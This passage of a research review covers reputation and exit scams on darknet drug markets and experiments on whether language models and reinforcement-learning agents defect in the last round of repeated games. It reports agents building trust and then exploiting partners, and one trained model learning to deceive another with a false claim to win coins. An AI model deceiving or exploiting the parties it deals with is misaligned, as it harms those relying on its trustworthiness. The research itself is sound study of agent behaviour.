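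Sellers had good reason to protect their ratings. When a seller's share of negative ratings was 10 percentage points higher in one month, her sales were about 20% lower the next month. This estimate compares each seller with herself and accounts for changes over time that affected the whole platform. The ratings may not have caused the whole drop, since a seller who is ill or running out of stock might both disappoint customers and sell less.

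The researchers also sorted 32,574 negative ratings by the reasons buyers gave. About 60% were about delivery problems, 29% about scams and 7% about the quality of the product. Scams reported by buyers therefore made up less than 1% of rated sales, though some of the delivery complaints may have involved orders sellers never meant to ship.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared these ratings with street purchases by undercover police in the United States. Buyers gave negative ratings to 0.9% to 3.2% of online heroin sales, depending on the platform, while 8.2% of the police's heroin purchases were rip-offs. They concluded that online quality was substantially higher. The comparison is weakened because laboratories tested the street drugs, while online buyers had to judge quality for themselves. The street purchases also date from 1981 to 2003, long before the online sales.

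A larger gap was that the ratings covered sellers but not the people who ran the platforms, so a buyer could choose a seller with a perfect record and still lose the payment to the operator. The Evolution theft hardly appears in the site's ratings because the rating system disappeared along with the money. Of the 88 platforms Bhaskar and colleagues list, 83 had closed, 37 through exit scams and only seven through police shutdowns.

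Traders kept using these markets after such losses. The day before Evolution closed, the drug markets had nearly 42,000 listings, almost half of them on Evolution. Five weeks later the total was 43,622. Listings don't measure sales, but sellers probably wouldn't have posted them without expecting customers. Much of the growth was at two smaller markets, Nucleus and Black Bank, which each added around 5,000 listings. Black Bank closed in an exit scam that May, and Nucleus did the same in 2016.

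### What it costs to start again under a new name

Evolution's closure also let researchers measure the value of a reputation. Sellers who moved to Agora had to open new accounts and lost their ratings, although they had done nothing wrong. Eschenbaum and Liebert identified these sellers by their public encryption keys, which customers use to send them private messages, and compared their prices with those of sellers already on Agora.

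Before the move, the most common rating among these sellers was 99.5% or higher. In the month afterwards it was between 93% and 93.5%, which put them in the bottom 15% of sellers. They gradually lowered their prices, by up to 9% on average after seven to nine weeks. Both ratings and prices recovered within about three months. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimate the average revenue loss at $4,800.

That is a small penalty for a seller who expects to trade for years. The median drug sale in Bhaskar and colleagues' data was worth about £40 (roughly $60). If the goods cost the seller half the sale price, she saves $30 on every order she doesn't ship, so 160 unshipped orders would cover the cost of starting again.

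The true penalty for cheating is probably higher. An honest seller could keep her encryption key so that her old customers could recognize her, but a cheat would have to abandon hers and find new customers. Eschenbaum and Liebert also estimate that a seller known to be good earns $1,650 more per week than an unproven one. If that difference lasted for the full 12 weeks, a new name would cost nearly $20,000. Even this higher figure limits how large a sum a reputation can protect.

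A seller who can easily get a new identity can defect late more than once. She can build up a good record, collect as many prepaid orders as possible, disappear, and start again with new customers under another name.

Markets can discourage sellers from cheating and returning under a new name by treating newcomers badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. At the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 points more than she would by cooperating. If she can change her name and find a trusting partner in the next round, she loses nothing. But if newcomers must cooperate for one round while an established partner defects, she loses 3 points by changing her name. She then gains from cheating only if the chance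 of another round is below two thirds.

Honest newcomers lose out too. Each loses 3 points in the first round while the established partner gains only 2, so the pair loses a point overall. Friedman and Resnick proved that this loss is hard to avoid. In a large population where players meet at random, can change their names and sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium supports significantly more cooperation than paying dues does. Dues only deter players who intend to come back, so they would not have stopped an operator who planned to retire on $12 million.

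## What language models do in an announced last round

In most game experiments with language models, the prompt (the text a model receives before each choice) states the number of rounds, so both players know from the start which round is last. A seller who plans to close her account, by contrast, is often the only one who knows which sale will be her last. In the announced last round, some models defect every time and others hardly ever, and a model's behavior in earlier rounds is a poor predictor of what it will do.

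### Ten rounds, announced in every prompt

Affonso's April 2026 study provides the broadest evidence, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games, including auctions, bargaining and trust games. Ten were cooperation games: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three games in which players pay into a shared fund, and three other group dilemmas. Before each choice, a model read the rules, the history of the match, the current round number and the total number of rounds, usually ten. Random pairs of letters, such as J and F, stood for the two actions, so that words like "defect" could not influence the choice.

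Sixteen models, most of them small and cheap, played one another, copies of themselves and fixed computer strategies, five times per combination. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, once each. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, the grim rule, always cooperating, always defecting and choosing at random.

The table gives cooperation rates in percent for eight of the models, averaged over the cooperation games and all opponents.

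| Model | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

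Affonso describes three patterns. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in most matches in the tenth and last round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds, then never in the tenth. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated, whatever its partner did.

Two models in the table fit none of these descriptions well. GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating in round 10 almost as completely as Gemini 3 Pro, although it comes from a different developer and had cooperated a little less beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperation rate did not change.

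The models played a modest number of matches. One of Affonso's supplementary notes lists as few as seven for each of the larger models, but the percentages fit the higher counts elsewhere in the study. Claude Opus 4.6's 56.9% is 41 matches out of 72, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 33 out of 61 in round 9 to none in round 10.

### What a rate of 57% means

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is far above the 3% to 4% of experienced students who cooperated in the last round of Embrey and colleagues' experiment. It understates how often the model cooperated with cooperative partners, because some opponents had been defecting since the first round. The model's cooperation rate had already fallen from 100% to 71% in round 2, once it could see its partners' first moves. Over the whole match, it cooperated 93% of the time after a partner cooperated and less than 5% after a partner defected.

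Of the 13 fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, about eight keep cooperating with a player who never defects first. A model that cooperated to the end with only those eight would have a last-round cooperation rate of 62%. This is only a rough comparison, since Affonso's averages include other games, but it suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in round 10 with most of the partners who were still cooperating.

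The change in cooperation from round 9 to round 10 is more informative than the level in round 10, because the mix of partners hardly changes between those rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in one more match in round 10 than in round 9, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 fewer.

Before round 10, a partner would have had trouble telling Gemini 3 Pro from Claude Opus 4.6. When its partner had cooperated, Gemini cooperated 78% of the time overall, but that average includes its defections in the last round. Without them, the rate would be about 87%, not far below Claude's 93%.

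Affonso compares Gemini 3 Pro's play with the model of Kreps and colleagues, in which selfish players build a reputation for cooperating and then exploit it. The text Gemini wrote before its choices fits this reading, since it often contained "trust" and "reputation" through round 9, then "strategic" and "defect" in round 10. However, a much simpler rule, defecting only in the last round, would produce the same choices. That rule is also the best plan against most of the cooperative opponents in the experiment. Against tit-for-tat at the standard payoffs, a player who defects only in round 10 earns 32 points, while one who always cooperates or who defects from round 9 earns 30. None of the fixed strategies is designed to start defecting late, so the experiment cannot show whether Gemini 3 Pro would defect earlier against a partner who was about to defect.

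### "Ten rounds" and "at least ten rounds"

A drop in cooperation in the last round could have causes other than the announcement, such as a habit of changing behavior after many rounds. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* by comparing a prompt stating that the interaction "lasts 10 rounds" with one stating that it "lasts at least 10 rounds". The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each played the prisoner's dilemma once with every other model and once with a copy of itself, which made 15 matches per version of the prompt.

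When the announced length was "at least 10 rounds", all five models cooperated in every round. When it was exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its matches. The other four cooperated to the end.

GPT-5's defection therefore depended on being told that nothing would follow. GPT-5 earned 32 points against each of the other models, which got 27. When two copies of GPT-5 met, both defected in round 10 and got 28 points each, while any two of the other models got 30 each.

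Pal and colleagues chose settings that make a model's answers nearly the same each time, and each pairing played only one match per version. The matches show a clear contrast for GPT-5 but give little evidence of how often the other models would defect if their answers varied more.

### One model, two opposite results

Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in the last round in January's study, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro never did in April's. The change in model version may not explain this difference, because the experiments differed in many other ways. The results for the one model that appears in both studies are another reason for caution.

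Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in every round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round matches, but only 20% of the time in Affonso's experiment. Uncooperative partners cannot explain the low rate, because the model cooperated less often after a partner cooperated (14%) than after a partner defected (22%).

| | Affonso | Pal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games | ten cooperation games | prisoner's dilemma only |
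| Llama's partners | other models, copies, fixed strategies | four other models and a copy |
| Letters for the actions | random, in random order | L for cooperating, always listed first |
| Form of the answer | the model could write out its reasoning | one letter, with no explanation |
| Randomness of answers | high | close to none |

The letters that label the actions could affect the results in both experiments. A model with a slight tendency to choose whichever option comes first would look cooperative in Pal and colleagues' version. This tendency can't fully explain the cooperation, because Llama 3.3 70B nearly always chose R when the prompt told it to exploit the other agent. Affonso's supplementary material suggests that the letter for cooperating could change from one round to the next, so a weaker model might misread the history and reward the wrong action.

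Nobody has varied these details one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. Until someone does, comparisons between model versions are more reliable within a single experiment than across experiments.

### When the models do not know which round is last

Pal and colleagues' second prompt also shows why it matters whether the models know which round is last. If the researchers had stopped after ten rounds without telling the models in advance, GPT-5 would have looked as reliably cooperative as the others.

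The correction by Pechon-Elkins and Chun, mentioned earlier, fixed a mistake of this kind. Their first release described matches of random length, with a maximum of 15 rounds, and said the players knew this maximum. Under those rules, the models would have known that round 15 was the last, and their cooperation rate of 89% to 95% through that round would be striking. But the prompts never gave the number of rounds, so the rate is not evidence of how the models behave in a known last round.

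The same audit found that some models reached the researchers' limit on reply length before stating a choice. The software then filled in a fixed action without flagging it. A default like this can make a model look perfectly consistent when it has not chosen anything. Affonso avoided the problem by excluding unreadable answers, which made up less than 1% of the total.

### Do some models value cooperation for itself?

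Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 and similar models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", worth doing for its own sake and not only for what it gains them later. Affonso concedes that the models may instead cooperate because they do not apply backward induction.

A player can defect in the last round without backward induction, because it only has to notice that no round follows. The alternative explanation should therefore be that some models do not act on the fact that a round is the last.

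The models' words are weak evidence for either view. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words and Gemini 3 Pro used it 1.4 times, and the Claude models still referred to fairness in round 10. A model merely continuing a cooperative pattern might write the same things.

A better test is to remove the earlier rounds. Pal and colleagues gave the same five models a single-round prisoner's dilemma and told them there would be no further interaction. Each model made the choice 50 times.

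| Model | Cooperated in a single round | Round 10 of a known ten |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 50 | always cooperated |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 50 | always cooperated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 50 | always cooperated |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 50 | always defected |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 of 50 | always cooperated |

GPT-5 treated the last round like a single-round game, as a selfish player should. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o always cooperated in the last round, round 10, although they never cooperated in single-round games, where defecting gained the same 2 points. They therefore can't have valued cooperation in every circumstance.

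That leaves two explanations for these models' behavior. They may be conditional cooperators, which reciprocate nine rounds of cooperation but have nothing to reciprocate in a one-round match. Or they may continue an established pattern without taking the end into account. Reuben and Suetens's method could distinguish the two. In a single round where the partner has already cooperated, a conditional cooperator would cooperate too, even though there is no pattern to continue.

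Another of Pal and colleagues' experiments slightly supports the second explanation for Claude Sonnet 4. They told the models the probability of another round, δ, which they set between 0.99 and 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with cooperation almost every time at δ = 0.99 and less than half the time at δ = 0.5. GPT-5 became slower to return to cooperation after a defection. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same choices at every value of δ. This was not necessarily a mistake, because steady cooperation with a grim partner still breaks even at δ = 0.5. But it suggests that the model's choices depended little on how much of the match lay ahead.

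None of this settles the question for Claude Opus 4.6, a later model that Pal and colleagues did not test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop from 61% to 32% in Affonso's data suggests that at least one Claude model responds to the last round, though not in every match.

How easily a single sentence from a user can change these models' behavior may matter more to the people who use them. Pal and colleagues' ordinary prompt already stated that the final reward was the total number of points. When they added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4 went from cooperating in all 50 first rounds to none, and it stopped returning a partner's cooperation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro also stopped cooperating in first rounds, while GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B still opened with cooperation every time. When they added "Think about fair outcomes" instead, all five models cooperated in every first round.

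### Reacting to the kind of ending

A model may distinguish fixed from open-ended matches without reacting to the last round of a fixed one. Teo (2026) found this in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. ("Level-k" describes players by how many steps they reason ahead about others.) The study used smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior.

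Four copies of a model played a game with a shared fund. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and every token a player put into the fund returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player who contributed a token therefore lost 0.6 tokens, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when the match had an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it was known to last ten rounds. The smaller models contributed about the same in both. The open-ended match would last only five rounds on average, half as long as the fixed one, so the largest model was probably not calculating how much it could gain from future cooperation. Teo interprets the result to mean that the model had picked up a general association between open-ended games and cooperation.

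When the prompt then announced the final round, the largest model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. In a separate test, it did respond to the other players, giving about half a token or more for each extra token they contributed.

The announcement in Teo's sample prompt is odd, though, because the prompt specifies ten rounds and lists the results of only two before stating that this is the final round. A model could reasonably have given more weight to the ten rounds than to the announcement. The test would be stronger if the announcement came after nine rounds of play.

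Teo suggests that last-round defection may require a larger model than any in the study. GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 3 models fit that idea, but Claude Opus 4.6 does not, so size alone cannot explain the behavior.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the chance that a match would stop after each round. Its tournaments combined two language models with ten fixed strategies, and the more successful players received more copies in the next phase. The prompts stated the chance of stopping and told the models to maximize their total score. The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated.

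| Chance of stopping | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Cooperation can be worthwhile at the first two values of δ, but not at δ = 0.25, well below the threshold of 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted to this, but GPT-4o mini did not. In that tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16 by the last phase, while GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third.

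With a 75% chance of stopping after each round, a match lasts one and a third rounds on average, so three quarters of all choices are first-round choices. Gemini's 2.2% cooperation rate must therefore mean that it defected from the start in nearly every match, rather than to punish its partners. GPT-4o mini also had few later rounds in which to retaliate, so its cooperation rate may have risen to 95.7% without any change in its willingness to cooperate.

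The researchers ran each tournament only once. The matches ended at random, so the tournaments measure whether a model takes the future into account, not late defection. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating when another round was unlikely but still possible, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro kept cooperating in round 10 of Pal and colleagues' study, which was the last round. The prompts may explain part of the difference, since one asked for the highest score and a written reason, and the other allowed only a single letter.

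### What changes with a new version

Affonso tested successive models of the same size class in one experiment, so they can be compared. These are their overall cooperation rates, from older to newer versions.

| Product line | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
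| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

Affonso summarizes the results as a 33-fold fall in cooperation among OpenAI's models and a sevenfold rise among Google's. The 33-fold figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller size class. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, cooperation fell eightfold. Affonso also mistakenly warns that a firm making this switch would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The defection rate rises from about 50% to 94%, which is less than double but still a drastic change for a partner who depends on cooperation.

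The larger models don't follow a steady trend. OpenAI's full-size models became much less cooperative and then mostly recovered, and cooperation in Google's Pro line fell by about 20 points in a single update. A firm could not have predicted either change from the developer or the direction of earlier updates.

Comparisons between small and large models need more care because they faced different opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small Claude model, cooperated 39.8% of the time, about 32 points less than Claude Opus 4.6. But Haiku's partners had cooperated in only half of the preceding rounds, compared with 72% for Opus's partners. If Haiku had faced the same mix of moves as Opus and responded to them as it did in its own matches, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%. That would remove about 14 points of the gap, although Opus probably prompted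 some of its partners' cooperation by cooperating itself.

Average cooperation rates can also hide differences between models in the last round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 differ by only 2 points overall, and both cooperated in every first round. In round 10, however, the older version cooperated 32% of the time and the newer one 59%. This could be the most important difference between them for a partner who has to pay before the final delivery.

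### What a deployer can infer

A firm that wants to know how its agent will act in a last round has to test that round directly. The prompt should state clearly when the match ends, and the partner should have cooperated until then, because defection against a hostile partner may only be retaliation. Repeating the match with a prompt that says only "at least ten rounds" shows whether the announcement causes the defection. The prompt should also include the instructions the agent will have in deployment, because a model that cooperates to the end under neutral wording may defect when its principal has asked for the highest possible profit.

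Such tests need more matches than most of these studies had. Claude Sonnet 4 did not defect in the last round of any of its five matches, but its true rate of last-round defection could still be as high as 45%, even if the matches were independent. After 60 such matches, the true rate could still be 5%. Points in a game may also be a poor substitute for money in a contract. Affonso notes that no one has tested whether these tendencies carry over to negotiations in ordinary language with real stakes.

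The other side's agent is harder to judge. Its record will usually consist of early and middle rounds, in which GPT-4.1 or Gemini 3 Pro would have looked like a dependable partner. Its owner may not disclose the model or may replace it during the contract. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Claude 4.6 models, already have successors, and results for one version do not carry over to the next.

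## Agents that learn late defection from reward or experience

The language models in the previous section read the rules of a game and then played it. Other agents learn by playing many matches and repeating whatever earned the most points. Such an agent can learn to defect in the last round without reasoning about trust or backward induction, because defecting there earns more points. Gemini 3 Pro, which never cooperated in round 10 of Affonso's matches, may have learned this from rewards during training or from the many texts that explain backward induction, but we can't tell which from its choices alone.

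### How payoffs teach a program to defect last

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and gradually favors those that bring more reward. One simple method, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation. After each round, the program updates the estimate for the action it just took, moving it part of the way towards the payoff it received plus the highest estimate for any action in the next situation.

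The table shows the values the program eventually learns when it plays a tit-for-tat partner at the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The values are for a round in which the partner is about to cooperate, assuming the program plays as well as possible afterwards.

| Rounds left, including this one | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | **5** |
| 2 | **3 + 5 = 8** | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 3 | **3 + 8 = 11** | 5 + 5 = 10 |
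| 4 | **3 + 11 = 14** | 5 + 8 = 13 |

Defecting in the last round gains the program 2 points. If it starts one round earlier, it gains 2 points in that round but loses 4 in the last, for a net loss of 2, because the partner copies the defection and the program gets 1 point instead of 5. Further from the end, a defection loses only 1 point overall, because the program has time to win the partner back by cooperating once while the partner defects. The program therefore learns to cooperate until the last round and defect there.

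The values for the last round settle first, because they don't depend on later rounds. The learner then uses them to correct the values for the round before, and so on back to the start. Backward induction works in the same order, but here defection stays in the last round because the partner never changes its rule. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) makes the general point that a partner who follows a fixed rule with a limited number of internal states leaves the learner with an ordinary single-player planning problem. Tit-for-tat has two such states, about to cooperate and about to defect.

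Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, saw a program learn late defection in a four-step version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and can brake or go straight. One player leads at each step and gains by going straight. A mediator let the program lead only while its total reward was no higher than the other player's. After 50,000 training matches, the program braked in the first three steps, which preserved its chance of leading again, and went straight in the fourth. When the mediator also threatened to transfer points between the players after the match, the program learned to brake in all four steps.

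### What the program must know about the end

A program can learn to treat the last round differently only if something in its situation marks that round. The round number marks it if every match has the same length, and a remaining budget can mark it just as well. For example, if a buyer pays £10,000 a month from a budget of £120,000, a balance of £10,000 identifies the last month.

If the program's only input is the moves from the previous round, it can't distinguish round 10 of a cooperative match from round 5, so it can't cooperate in one and defect in the other. Against tit-for-tat over ten rounds, the best rule of this kind is to cooperate throughout, which misses the 2 extra points available from defecting in round 10.

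A program that learns can pick up the length of a match even if its instructions leave it out. Pechon-Elkins and Chun's prompts gave the round number but not the total of 15. A program trained on thousands of those matches would never receive a reward after round 15, and could learn to defect in that round.

An agent that can anticipate the end may also start defecting before the last round. In a market game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), a language-model agent chose a quantity of 3.75 when cooperating. It raised this to 4.5 in round 9 and to 5.25 in the final round, which was the most profitable reply to its opponent. The agent was not learning from reward. A partner would find such a gradual shift hard to spot in round 9.

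Varying the length of training matches removes the fixed endpoint that agents can learn to anticipate. *AI4GCC -- Track 3* (2023), a proposal about simulated climate negotiations, suggests drawing the length at random for this reason. A developer can also keep a fixed limit and correct for it. *Fair collaborative vehicle routing* (2023) does this with a method from Pardo and colleagues (2018), in a bargaining game that could go on forever but stops after ten rounds in training. If the players reach the limit without an agreement, the program adds the estimated value of an imaginary eleventh round to the reward.

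The correction can reverse what a program learns about round 10. With the same tit-for-tat partner and δ = 0.9, if training stops after round 10 without the correction, cooperating in that round is worth 3 points and defecting is worth 5. Endless cooperation is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, and winning back a partner who is about to defect is worth 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27. When these future values are included, cooperating in round 10 is worth 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 and defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3, so cooperating is slightly better.

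This method suits a limit that exists only in training. Real contracts do end, so an agent that keeps learning from them could still discover that nothing follows the last payment.

### When both partners learn

If the partner can learn too, defection can spread to earlier rounds. Once both programs have learned to defect in round 10 whatever happens, cooperating in round 9 brings no later benefit. The first program to defect in round 9 gains 2 points, the other then has reason to follow, and cooperation can begin to unravel backwards from the end. The students in Selten and Stoecker's experiment moved their planned defections earlier under similar pressure.

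Language models that learn from reward can stop cooperating altogether. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in ten-round prisoner's dilemmas with the standard payoffs. Each model played against itself, and the prompts disguised the game by calling the actions A and B. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the models' rewards started above the level of mutual defection and gradually fell to it.

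This defection probably arises because ordinary reinforcement learning treats the partner as part of a fixed environment. Early in training, the partner doesn't yet punish defection reliably, so defection is profitable in any round, and both copies learn this at once. Unravelling from a known end is a less likely cause, because Piche and colleagues found no difference between training on matches of fixed and random length. If the last round were the problem, a random end should have protected cooperation.

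They also tested Advantage Alignment, which changes how the program learns from an action's "advantage", meaning how much better the action turned out than the average. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if it had a positive advantage for the program itself. Advantage Alignment adds a second term, which multiplies the action's advantage for the partner by the program's own advantages in earlier rounds. Much like tit-for-tat, this term makes the program more likely to help its partner if it has recently done well, and to hurt its partner if it has done badly.

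Because the added term depends on earlier rounds, it can still favor cooperation in the last round, when there is no future cooperation to protect. Consistent with this, in a comparison with three training runs, models trained with the method averaged 2.96 points per round against each other, above the maximum of 2.8 possible if both had always defected in round 10. Without the added term, they averaged 1.0, the score when both defect in every round. But across the three games in the study, up to two of eight runs ended in selfish play, and training a model from another family failed completely. The method also requires access to the partner's rewards during training, which a firm would rarely have for another firm's agent.

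A learner that faces a fixed partner finds whatever weakness that partner has, which need not be in the last round. Piche and colleagues trained a small model against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B in a coin-dividing game where the players' private rock-paper-scissors hands determined how much each valued the coins. The small model learned to claim that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted the claim and gave up coins. A new learner found no such weakness in a fixed partner trained with Advantage Alignment, and learned to cooperate with it.

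Uncertainty about the partner can also support cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), programs played half their matches against another learner and half against simple strategies with randomly chosen responses. The programs had to infer from the moves who they were facing, and they learned to cooperate. When the researchers revealed the partner's identity at the start, or removed the simple strategies, the programs ended up defecting.

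Weis and colleagues explain the result in three steps. Varied partners teach a program to adapt within a match. A program that adapts is open to "extortion", meaning a partner can steer it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two programs try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. The experiments support each step separately, but they don't test late defection. Every match had 100 rounds, which the researchers used as a stand-in for an endless game, and a single defection in round 100 would hardly change the average reward.

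### Programs and people in matches without a known end

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning programs with people in the same prisoner's dilemmas. No player knew of a last round. People's matches ended at random, with a continuation probability of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. The programs' matches had no end, but the programs discounted future rewards by a factor δ equal to that probability. They saw only the moves of the last one to three rounds. The study can therefore show how well programs learn to cooperate, but the programs had no way to learn to defect late.

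If both players defected, each got 25 points. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. If both cooperated, each got R points, where R was 32, 40 or 48. The researchers ran new sessions with 240 people for four of the twelve combinations of R and δ, and took the human data for the other eight from earlier experiments. The programs trained until their rules had stayed the same for 100 million rounds, up to a limit of a billion rounds, and then played 1,000 more. The table shows the human cooperation rate minus the rate for programs with the standard settings, in percentage points.

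| δ | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 | 21 | 42 |
| 0.75 | 19 | 59 | 37 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 41 | 23 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 27 | 28 |

People cooperated more than the programs in every case, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of the twelve. The gap was widest at δ = 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and programs less than 1%. By the formula used earlier, cooperation there needs a δ of only (50 − 40)/(50 − 25) = 0.4, so unprofitability does not explain why the programs failed to cooperate. But the ranking depends on the settings, since programs that tried random actions far more often during training cooperated slightly more than people when δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48.

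Where cooperation was most profitable, people mainly used tit-for-tat and the grim rule, but many of the programs learned to cooperate only after a round in which both had defected. Two programs that follow this rule alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection forever. A record that stopped after a round of defection would end with cooperation followed by defection, although neither program was reacting to an end. When the researchers had programs change partners within larger groups, this rule disappeared and the grim rule became common.

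### Lessons from short games

Agents can also learn from written advice, without any change to the model itself. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) gave four language models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) a "curriculum" of three short games before a ten-round shared-fund game. The first was a three-round prisoner's dilemma for two players, followed by a four-player version and a shorter shared-fund game. The prompts told the models to maximize their own scores. After each short game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which the researchers placed at the start of later prompts.

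Through the lessons, defection in the last round of one game led to defection in the first round of another. In one run, a Mixtral model defected in round 3 of the first game because no rounds remained, although its partner had cooperated twice. The lesson drawn from that game was that agents should either cooperate whatever happened or defect from round 1. The best reply to a partner who will defect in round 3 is instead to defect from round 2.

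In the four-player game, everyone cooperated at first and nobody did in round 3. The next lesson was to defect from round 1. A DeepSeek model later cited the four-player game when it defected in the first round of the ten-round game, where players had much more time to benefit from cooperation. Madmoun and Lahlou call this "learned pessimism".

In the ten-round game, each player received 20 tokens per round and could put any number of them into a fund. The researchers multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among the four players. Players could then pay 1 token to take 3 from another player. Each condition had about 30 runs.

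| Preparation | Average tokens per player |
|---|---|
| none | 211.7 |
| short shared-fund game only | 199.0 |
| all three short games, in random order | 182.0 |
| all three short games, in the planned order | 153.6 |
| the same, with neutral advice instead of lessons | 251.1 |

Agents that received the planned lessons contributed less and gave up sooner, but lower contributions can't explain all of their loss. If nobody contributes and nobody punishes, each player keeps 20 tokens a round and finishes with 200, and contributions can only raise the group's average. These agents averaged 153.6, so punishment must have destroyed at least 46 tokens per player. The lessons must therefore have led to costly punishment among the agents as well as making them less trusting.

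The neutral advice consisted of sentences such as a reminder to consider one's options carefully. The games were the same, which shows that the wording of the lessons caused the harm. References to inevitable betrayal and similar ideas appeared in 62% of the reasoning samples with the original lessons and in fewer than 5% with neutral advice. The curriculum was also unusually harsh, because it began with games so short that defection was hard to avoid. Madmoun and Lahlou did not test a sequence that started with games where cooperation succeeds.

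Players in the untrained groups also stopped contributing in the last round. A Qwen model with no lessons kept all its tokens in round 10 because no cooperation or punishment could follow. The curriculum was therefore not needed to produce last-round defection, but it gave players a reason to defect from the first round.

Madmoun and Lahlou contrast these results with the effect of letting agents talk. In a group hunting game, four players each earned 10 points if all of them hunted a stag, while anyone who hunted a hare earned 3 regardless of what the others did. Letting each player announce one word raised cooperation among four different models from 0% to 96.7%. But in this game, a player who expects the others to hunt the stag has no temptation to defect, even in the last round, because joining them earns the most. A believable announcement is therefore enough to secure cooperation.

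Talk helped less when agents could gain by defecting. In the ten-round shared-fund game, it raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the tokens but lowered average payoffs from 184.4 to 127.5, because other agents exploited and punished those that announced cooperation. Talk produced full contributions when the fund was multiplied by 4.0 instead of 1.6, but at that rate every token a player contributes returns exactly one token to that player, so the player loses nothing by contributing. These experiments give little reason to expect that promises would prevent defection in a last round.

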